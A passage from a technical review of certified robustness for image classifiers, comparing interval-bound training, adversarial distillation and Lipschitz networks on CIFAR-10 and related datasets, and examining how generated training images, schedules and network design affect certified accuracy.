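Another possible explanation is that MTL-IBP needs to train on each image many times, since the number of passes is also the average number of times training uses each image. But that would not explain why the networks ended up with the clean accuracy of ordinary training and no resistance to attack. The unfinished ramp is still an inference, though a strong one, because Altstidl and colleagues don't describe how their code measured the ramp.

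### No gain where the ramp finished

On this reading, seven of the α = 0.5 runs reached the full radius, and all seven have complete verification results. Five of the seven used generated images, and each certified fewer test images than the run of the same length that used none.

Some of that loss may come from the schedule. With 100,000 generated images and 260 epochs, the ramp would have ended at epoch 243, leaving only 17 epochs at full radius. De Palma and colleagues' learning-rate decays, at epochs 180 and 220, would both have come before that. The runs with 50,000 generated images are a fairer test because their ramp would have ended before the first decay. Their certified accuracy fell by 0.9 points at 260 epochs and 1.2 at 520, while their clean accuracy rose by 1.8 and 1.0 points.

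Losses this small could be chance. When Melis and colleagues trained MTL-IBP with three seeds in this test, certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.90 points, which gives the difference between two single runs a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The five losses are also not independent, because they share two baselines. If the 520-epoch baseline scored high by chance, all three losses measured against it would be too large.

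The extra images may also have moved the network along its usual trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. On the MTL-IBP front that Kaulen and colleagues found without extra images, certified accuracy falls by 2.2 points as clean accuracy rises from 55.03% to 58.82%. The three 520-epoch runs with generated images all lie within 0.4 points of a straight line between those two results. Lowering α could shift the accuracies in the same way without generated images.

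Adding up to 200,000 generated images brought no visible benefit at these settings. Altstidl and colleagues did not test larger numbers, which might help, since the gains in Lipschitz networks levelled off only at around a million images. The settings may also have affected the result, because they kept values that De Palma and colleagues had chosen for the original dataset.

Repeating the run with a million generated images and a ramp that ends at epoch 81 would be decisive and should take less than a day. Melis and colleagues needed only 4.4 hours of training and 10 hours of certification at this radius, on a slice of one A100, for a method that uses slightly more compute per step than MTL-IBP.

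### Why extra images may help less here

Extra images mainly help by narrowing the generalization gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. Altstidl and colleagues found that certified accuracy rose most where this gap shrank most in Lipschitz networks. Interval-bound training at 8/255 may leave little gap to close. The certified loss restricts the network so heavily that it classifies only about 54% of unperturbed test images correctly, and it may do little better on the training images.

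Altstidl and colleagues don't report training accuracies for MTL-IBP, so the evidence that the gap between training and test accuracy is small is indirect. At α = 0.5, doubling the epochs without adding images raised both clean and certified accuracy by about one percentage point. A badly overfitting network would more likely have got worse with longer training.

The runs at α = 0.05 fit this explanation less well. A lower weight on the certified loss should leave a larger gap and more room for new images to help, but at 520 epochs, 200,000 generated images raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points and lowered certified accuracy by 1.0. The incomplete verification makes the certified figure unreliable, but the results show no sign of a large gain.

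Generated images look more promising at smaller radii. The best MTL-IBP settings at those radii make the loss almost entirely adversarial, and adversarial training is known to benefit from generated images, though the benefit might not carry over to certified accuracy. Altstidl and colleagues tested MTL-IBP only at 8/255.

### Adversarial distillation

Teams can also try to make a network learn more from the images they already have. Distillation trains one network, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. These probabilities cover every class, so they contain more information than an ordinary label, which gives only the correct class. Melis and colleagues combine distillation with IBP in a method called AD-CERT.

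The teacher is an adversarially trained CNN7, which stays fixed, and the student is another CNN7. At each step, an attack finds a perturbation that misleads the student. The loss is

(1 − α) × KL(teacher on the clean image ‖ student on the attacked image) + α × IBP loss,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. This is the MTL-IBP loss with the teacher's probabilities in place of the ordinary label in the adversarial part. The IBP part still uses the true label.

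Suppose the teacher gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.70 for cat and 0.20 for dog, and the student gives the attacked picture 0.60 for cat. The ordinary label sets the target for cat at 1, so the gradient pushes up the student's cat score with a strength of 0.40. The teacher's target of 0.70 reduces that to 0.10. The push stops once the student matches the teacher, when its cat score is ln(0.70/0.20), or 1.25, above its dog score. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling however wide that margin gets. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target for the margin makes the training objective smoother.

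The student has to match the teacher on attacked images. In a test at 8/255 without the IBP loss, a student that matched its teacher only on clean images resisted attack on 0.52% of the test images, compared with 42.48% for the teacher. A student trained on attacked images did so on 41.64%.

The table compares AD-CERT with MTL-IBP and with CC-DIST, a method by Alessandro De Palma that matches the teacher's internal features instead of its output probabilities. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

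| Method | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, CTBENCH | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues | 79.10 / 64.61 | 51.87 / 35.74 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| CC-DIST, published | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

AD-CERT beats the CTBENCH version of MTL-IBP in all three tests, by 0.4 to 0.7 points of certified accuracy. Tuning alone has produced gains at least as large. On Tiny ImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues' MTL-IBP network has 2.5 points more certified accuracy than AD-CERT at nearly the same clean accuracy, though their version of CNN7 uses slightly more compute. At 8/255, Altstidl and colleagues trained MTL-IBP for 520 epochs with no teacher or extra images, and slightly exceeded AD-CERT in both clean accuracy (54.68%)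 and certified accuracy (35.95%). Melis and colleagues did little tuning, so AD-CERT might improve with more.

Over three seeds at 8/255, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% (standard deviation 0.15) and MTL-IBP averaged 35.05% (standard deviation 0.90). The difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error. AD-CERT's clearer advantage may be its more consistent results, but three runs are too few to establish that.

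Melis and colleagues also report that AD-CERT leads CC-DIST by 5.4 points at 2/255 when both methods use the same teacher and settings. Most of that lead comes from CC-DIST reaching only 59.80% in their set-up, compared with its published 64.60%. The shared settings were chosen for AD-CERT.

Distillation adds little computation to training. Each step needs one extra forward pass, through the teacher, and the teacher used for 8/255 took only 30 epochs to train. The choice of teacher made little difference at that radius, where four teachers gave certified accuracies between 35.21% and 35.84%. All four were trained on the original images. It would be worth testing whether a teacher trained with generated images would pass on some of their benefit without any change to the student's data or ramp.

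### Adding images without breaking the schedule

If a schedule is written in epochs, its number of training steps grows with the dataset. One example in auto_LiRPA's *Reproducing Our NeurIPS 2020 Paper*, the guide to a library for computing such bounds, trains on a tenth of MNIST with a ramp of 3,200 epochs. With 6,000 images in batches of 500, the ramp lasts 38,400 steps. With the same settings on all 60,000 images, it would last 384,000 steps. The following procedure avoids this problem and tests whether the extra images themselves help.

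1. **Measure the generalization gap of the baseline.** Compare clean and certified accuracy on the training and test images, with the same verifier for both. If the gaps are only a point or two, extra images probably have little to offer.
2. **Write the whole schedule in optimiser steps.** With batches of 128 images, 50,000 images take 391 steps. De Palma and colleagues' schedule for 8/255 then has a warm-up of 391 steps, a ramp that ends at step 31,671, decays at steps 70,380 and 86,020, and a total of 101,660 steps. None of these numbers should change when the pool of images grows.
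3. **Log the training radius.** Stop the run if the radius is below its target at the first learning-rate decay. At 8/255, a clean accuracy above about 80% late in training is another warning that the radius is too small.
4. **Run a control with copies.** Fill the enlarged pool with duplicates of the original images and train as planned. Certified accuracy should match the baseline. If it falls, the fault lies in the code, because the network has seen nothing new.
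5. **Add the generated images and retune α.** In the runs above, clean accuracy rose as certified accuracy fell, so a higher α may be needed to turn any benefit into certified accuracy. Compare Pareto fronts, with several seeds for each network.
6. **Verify the same test images for every network.** If complete verification would take too long, use one fixed random subset. A fixed number of hours covers fewer images for the networks that are harder to verify.

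## Adding training images to Lipschitz networks

Generated images did not visibly improve MTL-IBP, even in the runs whose ramp probably finished. But they raised the certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks in every configuration that Altstidl and colleagues trained with a million or more of them. The best gain on CIFAR-10 ranged from 1.6 to 5.3 points across configurations, with no extra computation per epoch. Certified accuracy stopped rising at about a million generated images, whereas Prach and Lampert found that it kept rising with every doubling of real training images.

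### Four networks and up to ten million images

Altstidl and colleagues tested the ℓ∞-distance net and SortNet at ℓ∞ 8/255, and LOT and GloroNet at ℓ2 36/255. GloroNet computes each layer's Lipschitz constant during training and builds the resulting certificate into the loss. The additional CIFAR-10 images came from a diffusion model that Zekai Wang's group had trained on the CIFAR-10 training set alone, and the pools ranged from 50,000 to 10 million images. Wang's group had selected its million images by classifier confidence, but Altstidl and colleagues drew theirs at random to separate the effect of quantity from that of selection.

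Every batch was 30% real and 70% generated images, and epoch length stayed fixed, so enlarging the pool of generated images changes only how often each one repeats. Over 600 epochs, each image from a pool of one million appears in training 21 times on average, and each image from a pool of ten million about twice.

The table shows the longest runs of the largest networks, except for the SortNet with dropout, where it shows the 3,000-epoch run, which did better than the longer one. The CIFAR-100 runs were not lengthened in the same way. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

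| Network | CIFAR-10, original images | CIFAR-10, with generated | CIFAR-100, original images | CIFAR-100, with generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-distance net (ℓ∞ 8/255) | 57.19 / 34.00 | 62.02 / 37.53 | 25.99 / 9.36 | 27.73 / 10.47 |
| SortNet with dropout (ℓ∞ 8/255) | 53.38 / 39.72 | 53.29 / 41.32 | – | – |
| SortNet without dropout (ℓ∞ 8/255) | 54.81 / 36.50 | 54.75 / 41.78 | 24.93 / 9.20 | 27.58 / 17.28 |
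| LOT (ℓ2 36/255) | 76.62 / 64.39 | 81.42 / 69.05 | 46.60 / 32.92 | 50.68 / 36.56 |
| GloroNet (ℓ2 36/255) | 79.33 / 65.21 | 80.28 / 68.12 | 51.57 / 36.41 | 51.71 / 38.90 |

SortNet's largest gains from added images are overstated because the baseline, SortNet without dropout, overfits the original images. On CIFAR-10, the gain is 5.3 points over this baseline but only 2.1 points over the best SortNet trained on the original images, which used dropout. The CIFAR-100 gain, from 9.20% to 17.28%, is probably overstated too, but there is no dropout baseline to check this.

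Each result comes from a single run, and the figures with generated images are for the best of three pool sizes, chosen using the test images. This selection made little difference for LOT, which gained 4.5 points with one million images and 4.7 with its best pool.

SortNet's 41.78% is almost six points above the same team's best MTL-IBP result at ℓ∞ 8/255. LOT's 69.05% dates from 2024, and later networks score much higher. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report 81.7% at the same ℓ2 radius for a 1-Lipschitz network with 512 million parameters. They also list results with and without generated images for a smaller LipNeXt and for BRONet, a Lipschitz network from Bo-Han Lai's group.

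| Network, CIFAR-10 | Generated images | Clean | ℓ2 36/255 | ℓ2 72/255 | ℓ2 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 68 million parameters | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |

Both networks gain more at larger radii, with improvements of 6–8 points at 36/255 and about 12 points at 108/255. Generated images may therefore help a team that cares about larger perturbations more than the standard test suggests. On CIFAR-100, the gains don't grow with the radius. On ImageNet, generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 37.6% to 40.7%, so the benefit isn't confined to small datasets.

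### More correct predictions or more stable ones

Certified accuracy can rise because the network classifies more images correctly or because more of its correct predictions become stable. Altstidl and colleagues compared their best networks trained with and without generated images on all 10,000 test images, and found that the two effects differed by architecture.

LOT's clean accuracy rose by more than four points, while its certified radii hardly changed. It certified about 450 more correct predictions and about 190 fewer wrong ones.

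SortNet became more stable without becoming more accurate. It certified about 1,260 more predictions than before, but only 460 of these were correct. The other 800 were wrong answers that no small perturbation can change, and certified accuracy doesn't count them. The share of certified predictions that are wrong therefore also matters to anyone who plans to rely on certificates in use, where the true class is unknown.

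### The generalization gap as a guide

Some configurations gained three times as much as others. Those that gained the most also had the largest drops in the generalization gap, which Altstidl and colleagues measured in clean accuracy. With enough generated images, the gap almost disappeared in every network.

SortNet is the clearest example. After 3,000 epochs on the original images, the gap was 4.16 points with dropout and 12.89 points without it. Adding generated images raised certified accuracy by 1.6 points with dropout and 4.3 points without it, or about 0.3 points more for each additional point of gap.

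This relationship is useful within one architecture. The team fitted a line for each network and found similar slopes for all but the ℓ∞-distance net, but the intercepts differed, so a ten-point gap in LOT doesn't predict the same gain as a ten-point gap in GloroNet.

Removing dropout made SortNet's gap and gain larger, but partly by making the baseline worse, so the final results matter more than the size of the gap. The version without dropout finished only 0.4 points ahead after 3,000 epochs and 1.1 after 6,000. Regularisation tuned on 50,000 images may be too strong once generated images are added, so it should be tuned again.

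### How to mix and filter the images

Altstidl and colleagues varied the share of generated images in each batch for the ℓ∞-distance net and a small LOT network to find the best mixture. Clean accuracy levelled off at 60% generated images and certified accuracy at 70%. Training on generated images alone gave better results than training on real images alone.

Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, ran a more detailed test on a larger network in the GloroNet family. They compared IDDPM, an older diffusion model, with EDM, a newer one that produces more realistic images. They also tried discarding the 20% of images that a separate classifier rated least likely to belong to their intended class. The table gives certified accuracy (%) at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

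| Generator | Filtered | Real : generated | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 : 0 | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| IDDPM | No | 1 : 1 | 75.6 | 46.5 |
| IDDPM | Yes | 1 : 1 | 75.9 | 47.6 |
| EDM | No | 1 : 1 | 76.1 | 47.3 |
| EDM | Yes | 1 : 1 | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| EDM | Yes | 1 : 2 | 77.1 | 49.2 |
| EDM | Yes | 1 : 3 | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| EDM | Yes | 0 : 1 | 75.4 | 47.6 |

Adding generated images matters far more than which ones are added. Even unfiltered images from the older generator added 6.4 points on CIFAR-10, while the better generator and the filter together added another 0.9. Filtering helped more on CIFAR-100, by about 1.1 points, because a generator that must distinguish 100 classes produces mislabeled images more often.

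Raising the share of generated images from 50% to 75% added 1.6 points on both datasets. Some of that gain could come from longer training, since the paper doesn't report whether every mixture processed the same number of images. Removing the real images lowered the result by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10, so they contribute something that the generator doesn't reproduce. No run used a share between 75% and 100%.

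The filter's classifier had been pre-trained on 940 million outside photographs, so a network trained on the filtered images has indirectly benefited from far more data than CIFAR-10. LipNeXt used the images that this team released, so its results probably have the same advantage. This advantage is unlikely to be large on CIFAR-10, where filtering added only 0.3 to 0.4 points, but a comparison with a method that uses only the original training set should mention it.

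Hu and colleagues explain the benefit differently from Altstidl and colleagues. They argue that Lipschitz networks underfit, and use much of their capacity to memorise outliers and images close to the boundary between classes. Generated images are easier on average, so mixing them with real ones frees capacity for learning a robust boundary. They observed that training accuracy did rise faster on generated images. But underfitting can't fully explain the benefit, because their own network did worse when trained on generated images alone, which they attribute to overfitting. In the *LipNeXt* paper, two of the same researchers found that certified accuracy fell when they enlarged the network without adding images, and they attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset.

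### Five points per doubling with real images

To measure how certified accuracy depends on the number of real images, Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They kept the total computation constant, so halving the number of images doubled the number of passes over them. Each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

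They repeated the experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-100. Across the three datasets, certified accuracy follows an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve when plotted against the logarithm of the number of images. CIFAR-100 shows the flat lower end, where a network with very few images does little better than chance. CIFAR-10 lies on the steep middle part. MNIST shows the upper end, where the curve flattens because certified accuracy can't exceed 100%.

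The architecture made surprisingly little difference. After long training, a plain fully connected network did about as well as a convolutional one, although convolutions help greatly in ordinary image classification. More computation on the same images also raised certified accuracy, but by less than adding images did, and with diminishing returns.

Prach and Lampert offer two informal reasons for the logarithm. In one, only a few nearby training images influence the prediction for a given test image, so the chance that the nth training image is one of them is proportional to 1/n. Summing 1/n over all the images gives roughly ln n, so each doubling of the training set adds about the same number of useful images.

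Their other reason concerns the distance from a test image to its nearest training image. If the images vary in about d* independent ways, this distance shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d*), which is close to a straight line in ln n as long as ln n is much smaller than d*. Measurements on CIFAR-10 gave a d* of about 28. Doubling the training set therefore brings the nearest neighbour only 2.4% closer, and halving the distance would take 2²⁸, or about 268 million, times as many images. They estimate that getting neighbours to within a distance of 1 would take about 10³¹ images. These figures illustrate the slow rate but aren't requirements for a real network, which does more than look up neighbours.

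### Why robustness can need so much more data

In the same paper, Prach and Lampert prove a theorem about how much training data robustness can require. For any number of training examples n, they construct a family of two-class problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple learner always reaches 100% clean accuracy. Yet every learner has a robust accuracy below 51% when averaged over the family, while guessing would give 50%.

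Each input in the construction has d features, where d is log₂ n rounded up, plus 7. All but the last are large and take the value +1 or −1 at random. A fixed table with randomly chosen entries assigns a class to each combination of these large features. The last feature has a tiny magnitude, δ, and its sign indicates the class.

An ordinary learner needs only the tiny feature, but a robust classifier can't use it because a perturbation of size δ sets it to zero. The robust classifier has to learn the table instead, and because the table is random, it can only do so by seeing the entries.

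With 50,000 training examples, for instance, d is 23. The 22 large features have 2²² (about 4.2 million) combinations, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. The learner can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy is at most 50.6%. Each additional large feature doubles the number of combinations, so the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

The theorem proves only that this can happen, and it may not happen with photographs. Photographs contain patterns a network can learn, such as the resemblance between cats, while a random table has none. People recognise objects both accurately and robustly, so it must be possible to do both.

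To see whether CIFAR-10 has anything in common with the construction, Prach and Lampert split its images into principal components. These are directions in the space of all pixel values, ordered by how much the images vary along them. The first components capture broad patterns of light and colour, and the last capture faint detail. Prach and Lampert then removed some of the components and trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on the resulting images.

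| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, clean test accuracy | Lipschitz network, certified training accuracy | Lipschitz network, certified test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

Components 513 to 3,072 correspond to the tiny feature. They hold only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network classifies 85% of test images correctly from them alone. The Lipschitz network gets almost nothing from them and loses only one percentage point of accuracy when they are removed.

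The first 16 components behave a little like the random table. They are large enough to be used robustly, but with them the Lipschitz network reaches a certified accuracy of 64% on its training images and only 31% on the test images. So on CIFAR-10, too, robust training rules out features that generalise well and leaves the network with features that are harder to generalise from. Even with all the components, certified accuracy is 31 points lower on the test images than on the training images, a gap that more data should narrow. These results don't show that CIFAR-10 needs exponentially many images.

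### Steady growth against a plateau

Altstidl and colleagues list results with both one million and ten million generated images for 27 CIFAR-10 configurations, not counting LOT's alternative learning-rate schedule. Going from one million to ten million changed certified accuracy by an average of 0.03 points, and the largest rise was 0.36. If certified accuracy rose by five points with every doubling, the same increase in images would have added more than 16 points.

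Certified accuracy does not improve monotonically with the number of generated images beyond one million, although Brau and colleagues cite this study for the claim that it does. Accuracy rose both from one to five million images and from five to ten million in only four of the 27 configurations. If the three accuracies were in random order, they would increase in one configuration in six, or four or five of the 27.

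Part of the disagreement with Prach and Lampert arises because the two studies cover different ranges of training-set size. Prach and Lampert's figure of five points comes from subsets of at most 50,000 real images, while Altstidl and colleagues' experiment starts at that size. Prach and Lampert also extended their own curve with up to a million generated images from Wang's group. Certified accuracy kept rising, but for 1-Lipschitz networks of a fixed size the gains eventually diminished, even though 3,000 passes over every training set gave the larger sets more computation. The two studies therefore agree that gains diminish as data is added, and the remaining question is why.

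**The generator was trained on only 50,000 real images.** Generating more images samples what it learned more fully but adds no new real ones. This must limit the benefit at some point, and generated images clearly help less than real ones. Adding a million of them improved LOT by 4.5 points, about what Prach and Lampert's trend would predict from doubling the number of real images. But the generator's small training set doesn't explain why the limit should come at one million, since adversarially trained networks have kept improving well beyond that with images from the same kind of generator.

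Increasing the number of generated images from one to ten million did not help more in longer runs, as it should have if LOT had needed more training to benefit from them. The larger pool added an average of 0.19 points to LOT after 200 epochs and 0.17 after 600, by which time LOT had seen each of the ten million images about twice. SortNet trained for 6,000 epochs, long enough to see each of them 21 times, and without dropout it gained 0.02 points. Longer training raised certified accuracy overall, but by about as much with one million images as with ten.

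**The task itself may limit accuracy.** Some images are ambiguous, so no classifier can label all of them correctly. The lowest error rate any classifier could achieve is called the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that requiring robustness raises this minimum, because each image's label must also hold for all its neighbours.

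Suppose one-dimensional data has class A spread evenly between 0 and 1, and class B between 1 and 2. The classes don't overlap, so a classifier with its boundary at 1 is always right. But a perturbation of radius 0.1 can push any point between 0.9 and 1.1 across the boundary. Those points make up 10% of the data, and moving the boundary doesn't help, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 90%. If the classes were more than 0.2 apart, a classifier could reach 100%.

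For CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 2/255, Zhang and Sun calculate a ceiling of 67.49%. The best interval-bound networks reach about 65% in that test, so this ceiling would leave them almost no room to improve. However, the calculation depends on how likely every possible image is in each class. Zhang and Sun estimated this with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around each known image and adds up the bumps. With 3,072 pixel values per image and a few thousand images per class, the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on the chosen width of the bumps, so the 67.49% is an estimate rather than a proven limit.

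There is also evidence that the ceiling is too low. According to Brau and colleagues, the best adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 74%. That figure is for ℓ∞ 8/255, a radius four times as large, where the ceiling should be even lower. The ceiling could still hold, but only if the attacks used to measure robust accuracy miss a great many successful perturbations.

Zhang and Sun anticipate the objection that real classes are well separated. They reply that photographs lose information, and that when people relabelled CIFAR-10 images, they disagreed about more than a third of them. This disagreement shows that some ambiguity exists, but we can infer little from it about how much ambiguity reduces certified accuracy, since one dissenting vote is enough for an image to count as ambiguous.

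The best explanation is that the network stops benefiting from more images. LOT levelled off at 69% at ℓ2 36/255 with about a million generated images. Hu and colleagues reached 78.1% with just as many, and LipNeXt reached 81.7% with images from the same source. Since these networks got 9 to 13 points further, neither a limit in the images nor a ceiling in the task can have stopped LOT at 69%. The generalization gap also supports this explanation. Once it has closed, a network does as well on new images as on those it trained on, and more images can't improve it. Altstidl and colleagues saw the plateau at every network size they tested, but their largest networks were small compared with LipNeXt. The next section discusses how much size matters.

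### Why adversarial training keeps improving

Adversarial training also benefits from generated images, and its gains continue for longer as more images are added. Altstidl and colleagues cite experiments by Sven Gowal's group in which increasing the number of generated images from one million to 100 million raised robust accuracy by 2.65 points with one network and 2.52 with a larger one. Training the 74% network that Brau and colleagues describe took 300 million different generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

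These gains come slowly. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so Gowal's group gained about 0.4 points per doubling. The group that reached 74% fitted a scaling law that levels off at around 90%, and predicted that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many as it had used.

Altstidl and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from which functions the networks can learn. A 1-Lipschitz network can't change its output abruptly between neighbouring images. In theory, the training loss of a network restricted in this way approaches its test loss as the dataset grows, so a finite number of images is enough to close most of the gap. An adversarially trained network has no such restriction. It learns to be smooth only around its training images, so it needs many more of them. The study doesn't test this hypothesis directly.

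The best proportion of generated images also differs. In adversarial training, robust accuracy drops clearly when more than about 70% of the images are generated. The drop was much smaller in Altstidl and colleagues' Lipschitz networks. Advice on data from the much larger adversarial training literature therefore needs checking before use in certified networks.

### A procedure for adding images

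1. **Measure the gap first.** Train on the original images and compare clean accuracy on the training and test sets, using the original images without augmentation for both. Do the same for certified accuracy. A gap of about 4 points went with a gain of 1.6 points in SortNet, and a gap of 13 with a gain of 4.3.
2. **Add about a million generated images.** For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ready-made sets exist. For another dataset, train the generator on the training images only, and never on the test images. The figure of one million comes from datasets with 50,000 small images, and nobody has established the equivalent for larger ones. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues used two million, fewer than two for each real image.
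3. **Fill 70% to 75% of each batch with them.** Keep the number of training steps the same as in the baseline, so that any gain comes from the images.
4. **Filter if there are many classes.** Discard the fifth of the images that a classifier finds least typical of their label. If that classifier has seen outside data, say so when reporting the result.
5. **Measure the gap again, on the same original images.** Generated images are easier to classify, so including them would make training accuracy look too high. If the gap is down to a point or two, stop adding images. If it is still wide, try five million, although in the published runs this made no reliable difference.
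6. **Loosen the regularisation.** Try less dropout and weaker penalties, since the generated images now do part of that work. Compare the result with the best baseline on the original images, which may need the dropout that the new network does without.

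## Choosing the size and shape of a Lipschitz network

A larger network built from the same layers does better with generated images, as we would expect if the network itself limited LOT to about 69% on CIFAR-10. In the *LipNeXt* paper, Hu and colleagues list one that reached 76.4% at the same ℓ2 radius, 36/255, with 59 million parameters, well over twice as many as the usual 20-layer LOT network.

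For years, though, adding parameters had improved certified accuracy very little. In *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, Wang and Manchester (2023) introduced the Sandwich layer and certified 24.7% of Tiny ImageNet's test images at 36/255 with 39 million parameters. A network of SLL layers, an earlier design from Alexandre Araujo's group, certified 23.0% with 1.1 billion parameters, 28 times as many. Size had helped SLL somewhat, since its 167-million-parameter version certified only 19.5%. On CIFAR-100, however, a 236-million-parameter SLL network certified 36.5%, compared with 35.3% for a 26-million-parameter Sandwich network.

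### Why extra size was wasted

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an upper bound on the network's constant, which is exact only if every layer stretches the same input change by its maximum. Wang and Manchester tested this by fitting small networks with a Lipschitz limit of 1 to a square wave. In the network with orthogonal layers, each layer came within 1% of its own limit for some change, but the whole network reached only 74% of its limit. The Sandwich network reached 99.9% because its design accounts for neighbouring layers together.

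Residual networks, the standard way to build deep image classifiers, had a worse version of this problem. A residual block adds the output of a small sub-network g to its input, so r(x) = x + g(x). If g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K. The block reaches that bound only when x and g(x) change in the same direction, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles. If K is 1 and the two changes are exactly at right angles, the block stretches distances by √2, while the bound is 2. Over 12 such blocks, the true stretch is 64 and the bound is 4,096, so the certified radius is 64 times smaller than it could be.

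**Vanishing gradients.** Training sends a gradient backwards through every layer, and a 1-Lipschitz layer can shrink that gradient but never enlarge it. If each layer keeps 80% of the gradient's length, only about 1% is left after 20 layers. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve the length of every vector. ReLU doesn't preserve length because it sets negative values to zero, so most Lipschitz networks instead use MaxMin, which sorts values in pairs and discards none.

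**Compute and memory use of orthogonal layers.** An ordinary training step doesn't keep a matrix orthogonal, so most designs train unrestricted parameters and convert them into an orthogonal matrix at every step. LOT does this with repeated steps of Newton's method, and the Cayley layer does it by inverting a matrix. For convolutions, both repeat the conversion at every spatial frequency, using complex numbers. Networks like these did not easily fit in memory with ImageNet's usual 224 × 224-pixel images.

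### Three designs that made size useful

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) introduced LiResNet, a residual network whose blocks compute x + Conv(x) and then apply the activation. The sum x + Conv(x) is itself a convolution, with 1 added to the central weight that connects each channel to itself, so its Lipschitz constant can be estimated directly, without the loose sum 1 + K. The paper compared LiResNet with a plain convolutional network and an ordinary residual network, all with 256 channels and the same loss. The table gives certified accuracy (%) at ℓ2 36/255.

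| Dataset | Blocks | Plain convolutional | Ordinary residual | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 64.0 | 60.3 | 65.5 |
| | 12 | 59.2 | 60.0 | 66.3 |
| | 18 | Training failed | 60.1 | 66.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 36.5 | 33.5 | 37.2 |
| | 12 | 35.0 | 33.5 | 37.8 |
| | 18 | Training failed | 33.6 | 38.0 |

Only LiResNet benefited from depth, and tripling its depth added about one point. Its larger achievement was certifying 35.0% of the ImageNet validation images, apparently the first deterministic certificates at full image size. Checking all 50,000 images took less than a minute.

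In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu and colleagues then put eight fully connected (dense) layers of 2,048 units near the end of LiResNet to add parameters with little extra computation. These layers add about 34 million weights, but a dense layer uses each weight only once per image, whereas a convolution reuses it at every position. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 70.0% to 73.4% with eight dense layers, and only to 73.7% with 16. Making the dense layers orthogonal, with a residual connection in each, brought the eight-layer version to 75.6%. Another attempt to add capacity, using layers that mix information across the whole image, gained at most 0.3 points.

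Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, made orthogonal convolutions cheaper. Their layer builds its weight matrix from a tall, unrestricted matrix V:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This matrix reverses the directions spanned by V's columns and leaves all directions at right angles to them unchanged, so it preserves length. For example, if V is the single column (1, 1), W turns (3, 1) into (−1, −3), which has the same length. The matrix to invert has only as many rows and columns as V has columns, and the formula needs no iterative approximation. LOT does, and its Newton steps can fail to produce an orthogonal matrix from some starting weights, which would invalidate the certificates.

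The resulting network, BRONet, certified 70.6% on CIFAR-10 without generated images, compared with 69.8% for the LiResNet with dense layers. The choice of layer now matters much less than it did for SLL and Sandwich. With generated images, networks of 59 to 83 million parameters built with seven different types of layer all scored between 76.4% and 78.3%.

### How LipNeXt trains a billion parameters

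LipNeXt removes the conversion step altogether. Hu and colleagues start with orthogonal weight matrices and change them only in ways that keep them orthogonal:

1. Compute the ordinary gradient and remove the part that would make the matrix X non-orthogonal.
2. Scale the result by the learning rate to get a small matrix A that is skew-symmetric, meaning that flipping it across its diagonal reverses every sign.
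3. Replace X with X·exp(A). The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is a rotation, so the new X is orthogonal too.

In two dimensions, suppose A has zeros on the diagonal and −0.03 and 0.03 off it. Then exp(A) is a rotation by 0.03 radians. An ordinary step would instead multiply X by I + A, which also stretches it by 0.045%. After 10,000 such steps, X would stretch distances about 90-fold.

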